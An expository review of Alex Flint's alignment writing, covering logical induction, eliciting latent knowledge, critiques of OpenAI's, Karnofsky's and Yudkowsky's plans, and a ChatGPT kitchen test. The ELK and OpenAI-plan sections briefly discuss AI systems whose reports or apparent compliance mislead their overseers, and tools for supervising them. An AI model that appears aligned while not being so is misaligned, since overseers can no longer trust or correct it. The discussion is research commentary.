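Flint ran into the same difficulty some years later, when commenting on a post about teleosemantics, the view that a thing refers to whatever some process optimized it to refer to. Flint objected that to learn what the concept "thermodynamics" refers to, one would have to look into the minds of the people who shaped it, then explain what their concepts refer to, and so on backwards. Ramana Kumar, another commenter, answered that some of this optimizing needs no mind, so the chain can end, though perhaps only after including much of the history of life. The sequence ends with a literature review from July 2021, without reaching a definition that Flint accepted.

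### Risk without agents

By then Flint had no satisfactory account of agency or of knowledge. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks AI is dangerous, because the usual argument depends on such notions. The argument is that an AI system will have goals and pursue them competently, and that people will lose control to it as a result.

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) avoids agency, goals and consequentialism altogether. Flint later summarized the greatest worry as people gaining power quickly through AI and misusing it, more than people losing power. Flint reread the post after machine learning models had improved and thought its arguments had become more relevant.

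This version of the argument needs only two claims, that AI will rapidly increase what people can do and that people handle rapid increases in power badly. It would hold even if no machine ever had a goal of its own. The reviewer's complaint about pandemics still applies, though less strongly, because the argument doesn't single out AI. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses also bring sudden power. But in this case the same remedies, slowing down and limiting access, would help with all of them.

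The argument is less useful for designing an AI system. A machine that does exactly what its user asks would solve most or all of the usual problem, but in the view of Flint's epistemic minimalist, it could give people too much power too soon.

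## Commentary, a test of ChatGPT, and teaching

In 2022 Flint turned from developing definitions to explaining and criticising other people's ideas. In *Logical induction for software engineers*, he explains a theory from Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) and supplies working code for it. Their paper, *Logical Induction*, showed how a program could assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims it had not yet proved or refuted.

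Probability theory requires a reasoner to take account of every logical consequence of the evidence at once. No program can always do this, because no general procedure can find all the consequences. Logical induction sets a weaker standard that a program can meet. Flint considers this the real point of logical induction and the uncertainty about mathematics a by-product.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

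A logical inductor, a program that meets the theory's standard, uses its degrees of belief as prices. If its degree of belief in a sentence is 0.6, it will buy or sell a token for 60 cents, and the token pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Traders can win money from it for a while, but no trading program that runs in a reasonable time can keep winning without limit while risking only a limited loss.

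The inductor therefore looks for prices at which a trader has almost nothing to gain. In a simplified version of Flint's worked example, a trader buys one token if the price is below 70 cents, buys less as the price rises from there, and buys nothing at 80 cents or above. At 50 cents it could gain 50 cents. At 75 cents it buys half a token and could gain 12.5 cents, and at 80 cents it can gain nothing.

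Flint's code tries one set of prices after another until the trader's largest possible gain is below a tolerance, which starts at 50 cents and halves with every update. A price of 75 cents is good enough at the second update, when the tolerance is 25 cents, but not at the fourth, when it is 6.25 cents. The tolerances add up to no more than $1, so the trader can never win more than that.

The search can fail if a trader's demand jumps. Suppose a trader buys one token when the price is below 50 cents and sells one when it is 50 cents or above. The trader then stands to gain at least 50 cents at any price, so the inductor has no good price to choose. If demand has to change gradually from buying to selling, it is zero at some price, and the inductor can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable prices exist for many sentences at once.

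A reader asked whether each trading algorithm produces a new policy at every step. Flint confirmed that it does, though he admitted this seems a little strange. The quantity a trader buys depends on the price, but the inductor can't set the price without first computing what the trader would do at every possible price. So the algorithm has to output a function from prices to quantities, written as a formula that the inductor can take apart. This function may change as new evidence arrives, so the algorithm outputs a new one at each step.

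To deal with every possible trader, the inductor goes through a list of all trading programs, adding one to a combined trader before each update. It limits how much each program can lose, and the foolish ones eventually drop out. If it simply added up their trades, a foolish trader's $5 loss would hide a clever trader's $5 gain. Every trader eventually joins the combination, so each has only a limited time to profit unchecked.

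Flint called logical induction "a practical alternative to probability" in the notice for his April 2021 talk, *Alex Flint on a software engineer's perspective on logical induction*. In the later guide, he called it highly impractical because the running time grows at least as a triple exponential in the number of sentences. A commenter named Scott, presumably Garrabrant, said the guide was mostly accurate.

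### Extending human concepts

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, which Flint wrote with several co-authors, addresses an unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had named the problem and asked for comments on it. Donors and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported the work. As an example of the problem, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what the cameras will show after a complicated plan. Thieves may have fooled the cameras, so people also want a reporter, a program that examines the system's internal workings and answers whether the diamond is really still there.

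Flint and the co-authors imagine a method that automatically finds such a reporter and guarantees that it never answers yes when the truth is no, and that it answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones people can label themselves. Since every new yes is certain to be correct, people can add it to the training data and run the method again. If the method can always find another case, the process can end only with a reporter that is right about everything.

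They find this hard to believe, because in unfamiliar cases the right answer depends on what people care about. A diamond turned into its mirror image is still a good diamond. A dog changed the same way would have healthy organs but would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. To judge the dog's health, a reporter would need information about why the change matters for dogs and not for diamonds, yet it learned only from neutral factual questions. Flint and the co-authors suspect that no method can give both guarantees after learning only from easy cases, but they did not prove it.

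One reader pointed out that always handling one more case does not guarantee handling every case. A classifier for short essays, for example, could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. It would improve forever without learning to judge a long essay. Flint accepted that the guarantee might have to cover a percentage of the remaining cases instead.

A stronger objection is that the argument starts by excluding cases where the question has no clear answer, then relies on those cases for its puzzle. Another reader suggested that the reporter could call these cases ambiguous, and people could stick to plans that get a clear yes. Flint thought that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human values. The dog example supports this, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was clearly healthy.

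### Replies to three alignment plans

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all other alignment problems. People would reward models for good answers and use other models to help evaluate answers that are difficult to judge. Eventually, models would write the alignment research and people would review it.

In *Notes on OpenAI's alignment plan*, Flint compared the plan to training a program to play Go by having people who don't know the rules rate its moves. Programs became good at Go by playing the actual game. OpenAI hoped to make judging easier by splitting hard questions into smaller ones. Flint doubted that this would work for real insights, because people choose the smaller questions using the assumptions that an insight would overturn. He also doubted that rewarding a model for one insight would make a different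 one more likely, since the model might just write more essays about the first.

Flint suggested rewarding the model according to whether the AI systems it designs follow a person's intentions. A reader replied that trainers can see only whether a system appears to follow them, so they may reward one that doesn't. Flint agreed, and called finding a better signal the basic challenge of alignment. The exchange undermines his proposed remedy but not his criticism. Another commenter, NickGabs, argued that a superintelligent model could judge its own research at least as well as people could, and that the lack of real-world feedback is a difficulty of the alignment problem itself. That seems right, though OpenAI's plan would still have to overcome this difficulty.

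Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had proposed three ways to supervise AI systems: decoding what goes on inside them, limiting their abilities to make them safer, and having different systems check one another. In *Response to Holden's alignment plan*, Flint objected that human institutions already use these tools on people. Managers try to find out what motivates people, ban some relationships at work because they are too hard to oversee, and have departments review each other's decisions. Yet human institutions together, he argued, have raised the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity. Flint wanted a theory of what makes a system trustworthy before anyone applied the same tools to AI.

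A commenter replied that developers can combine these tools with training methods that nobody can use on people, and that most institutions were never designed to promote human flourishing. This weakens the comparison a good deal. Developers can also put the same AI system through thousands of tests, which no employer can do with a member of staff. Flint judges institutions by their combined effect but allows that some may reduce risk, and anyone designing checks for AI would copy those.

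The oldest of the three plans dates from 2004, when Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they were wiser, and act on that. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. Flint (2022), in *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, agreed that wisdom is the right thing to aim for, but argued that the proposal leaves the hardest choices to whoever builds the system. He illustrated them with four thought experiments:

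- A robot vacuum cleaner gets a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planner. It cleans more floors but never questions its goal, so it is unclear what sort of thing can become wiser at all.
- An AI acts on what a wise person would dream about. This sounds absurd, but the proposal does not explain why the person's desires would be a better guide.
- A program learns from Flint's tweets how often each word follows another. This is far too crude a copy of Flint to grow wiser, but nobody knows how detailed a copy would have to be.
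- Researchers who believe in astrology build it into a simulated world. A person who lives there for ages, supposedly growing wiser, comes out believing in astrology.

Mistakes of this kind would be hard to catch because the proposal tells designers not to check the result before using it. The reason given is that they might mistake real wisdom for nonsense, but they might equally mistake nonsense for wisdom. Some supporters would first build an AI that works out what its designers mean, then tell it to carry out the proposal. Flint replied that the designers have no clear meaning for it to find.

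One commenter, whose own research adds further steps between the designers and the final goal, defended this approach. The commenter argued that writing down directly what is good would impose the writer's values on everyone, much like installing a benevolent dictator. They thought that having a machine learn people's values was less hopeless, and that giving it feedback on how well it learns them was less hopeless still. They conceded that the scheme fails if people don't put enough good information into each step, which is much the same point Flint was making. But the reply shows why extra steps may be worth having even if they don't solve the whole problem.

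### A kitchen test and driverless cars

Around the start of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Flint tested whether it could respond to real-world events. As he describes in *ChatGPT struggles to respond to the real world*, he stood in the kitchen and asked it to guide him through a recipe that called for milk in a saucepan. Each instruction had to take ten seconds or less. For comparison, a friend in another room guided him through the task by text message.

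ChatGPT never gave specific instructions, and it did not keep track of which items Flint had fetched or whether the milk was in the pan. With enough prodding it would play the role, but Flint felt that he was doing all the work. The friend understood the situation easily.

The comparison was small and informal, and the friend already knew the kitchen. Flint didn't think this explained the difference, but he wanted to repeat the test with better controls. A reader suggested that ChatGPT might have seen few conversations made up of ten-second instructions. Flint suspected a deeper cause, that ChatGPT had learned to satisfy idle curiosity without learning much about how the world works, though he said the experiment had not yet shown this.

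The result is now out of date, and a current model would very probably pass Flint's test. In 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires keeping track of far more than the state of one saucepan. Phone assistants can also use the camera while they give advice, so the user no longer has to describe everything in text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helps Ram Pillai improvise in the kitchen* (2026) describes a student who turns to ChatGPT when an ingredient is missing or a dish tastes wrong, but it is a customer story chosen by the company and doesn't measure how reliably the model follows a cook from step to step.

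Flint raised a similar doubt about robots in a review of a 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn about how advanced AI might think. Flint, a founder of the delivery-robot company Zippy.ai, objected that AI did almost nothing sophisticated in the physical world and that self-driving cars "still aren't a reality". The site user Raemon replied that robot cars already existed. Raemon thought AI was mostly missing from systems where failure has severe consequences, and that this could be as true of critical computer systems as of moving machines. Flint asked whether Raemon had ever ridden in a car without a safety driver.

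Many people could now answer yes, since Waymo's driverless cars give hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so the objection about cars no longer holds. The objection about general-purpose machines is harder to dismiss, because a robotaxi does only one job, and its success does not show that a robot could tidy a house or work on a building site.

### A course and some code

*Announcement*, posted from Flint's forum account in January 2025, advertised a mathematics course. In it, Gergely and Kōshin introduced themselves as members of ALTER, a non-profit that works on long-term risks, and the Monastic Academy. Kōshin is almost certainly Flint, who answered comments on the post from the same account. Gergely was to give the lectures, and Kōshin helped with logistics. Gergely has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had spent two years working with Vanessa Kosoy, who is looking for a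 mathematical theory of how agents learn.

The course was a six-week trial starting in the week of 17 March 2025. Each week had a one-hour video lecture, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems. Applicants needed the skills of a university mathematics student, though not a degree, and had to submit solutions to entry questions. The fee was $200, but with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, participants would get back $25 for each week they attended and $50 for finishing, so those who attended everything would get the full fee back. Gergely and Kōshin later reported a very promising number of applications.

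Much of the material was about how many examples a learner needs. One topic was PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For example, a program might have to choose among 1,000 rules, one of which is always right. A rule that is wrong more than a tenth of the time has less than a 0.9 chance of getting one random example right, so its chance of getting 100 right in a row is below 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. Even with 1,000 such rules, the chance that any of them gets all 100 right is below 3 per cent. A program that picks a rule with no mistakes on the 100 examples will therefore very probably have one that is wrong at most a tenth of the time. Other topics included bandit problems, in which a learner has to balance trying new options against using the best one so far.

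Around September 2025 Flint asked for advice on another piece of code, a Python program that compares decision theories. Its core of about 45 lines covered three theories. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence of. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other people may be able to predict. Flint wanted to add updateless decision theory, which in its later version chooses a complete plan in advance, with an action for everything the agent might observe.

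The program couldn't represent observations, so it couldn't yet handle problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. A selfish traveller has no reason to pay once in town, so a driver who foresees this won't offer the ride. The program would have to represent the traveller seeing that the rescue has already happened. Flint asked readers how to add observations, and hoped to turn the project into a full post.
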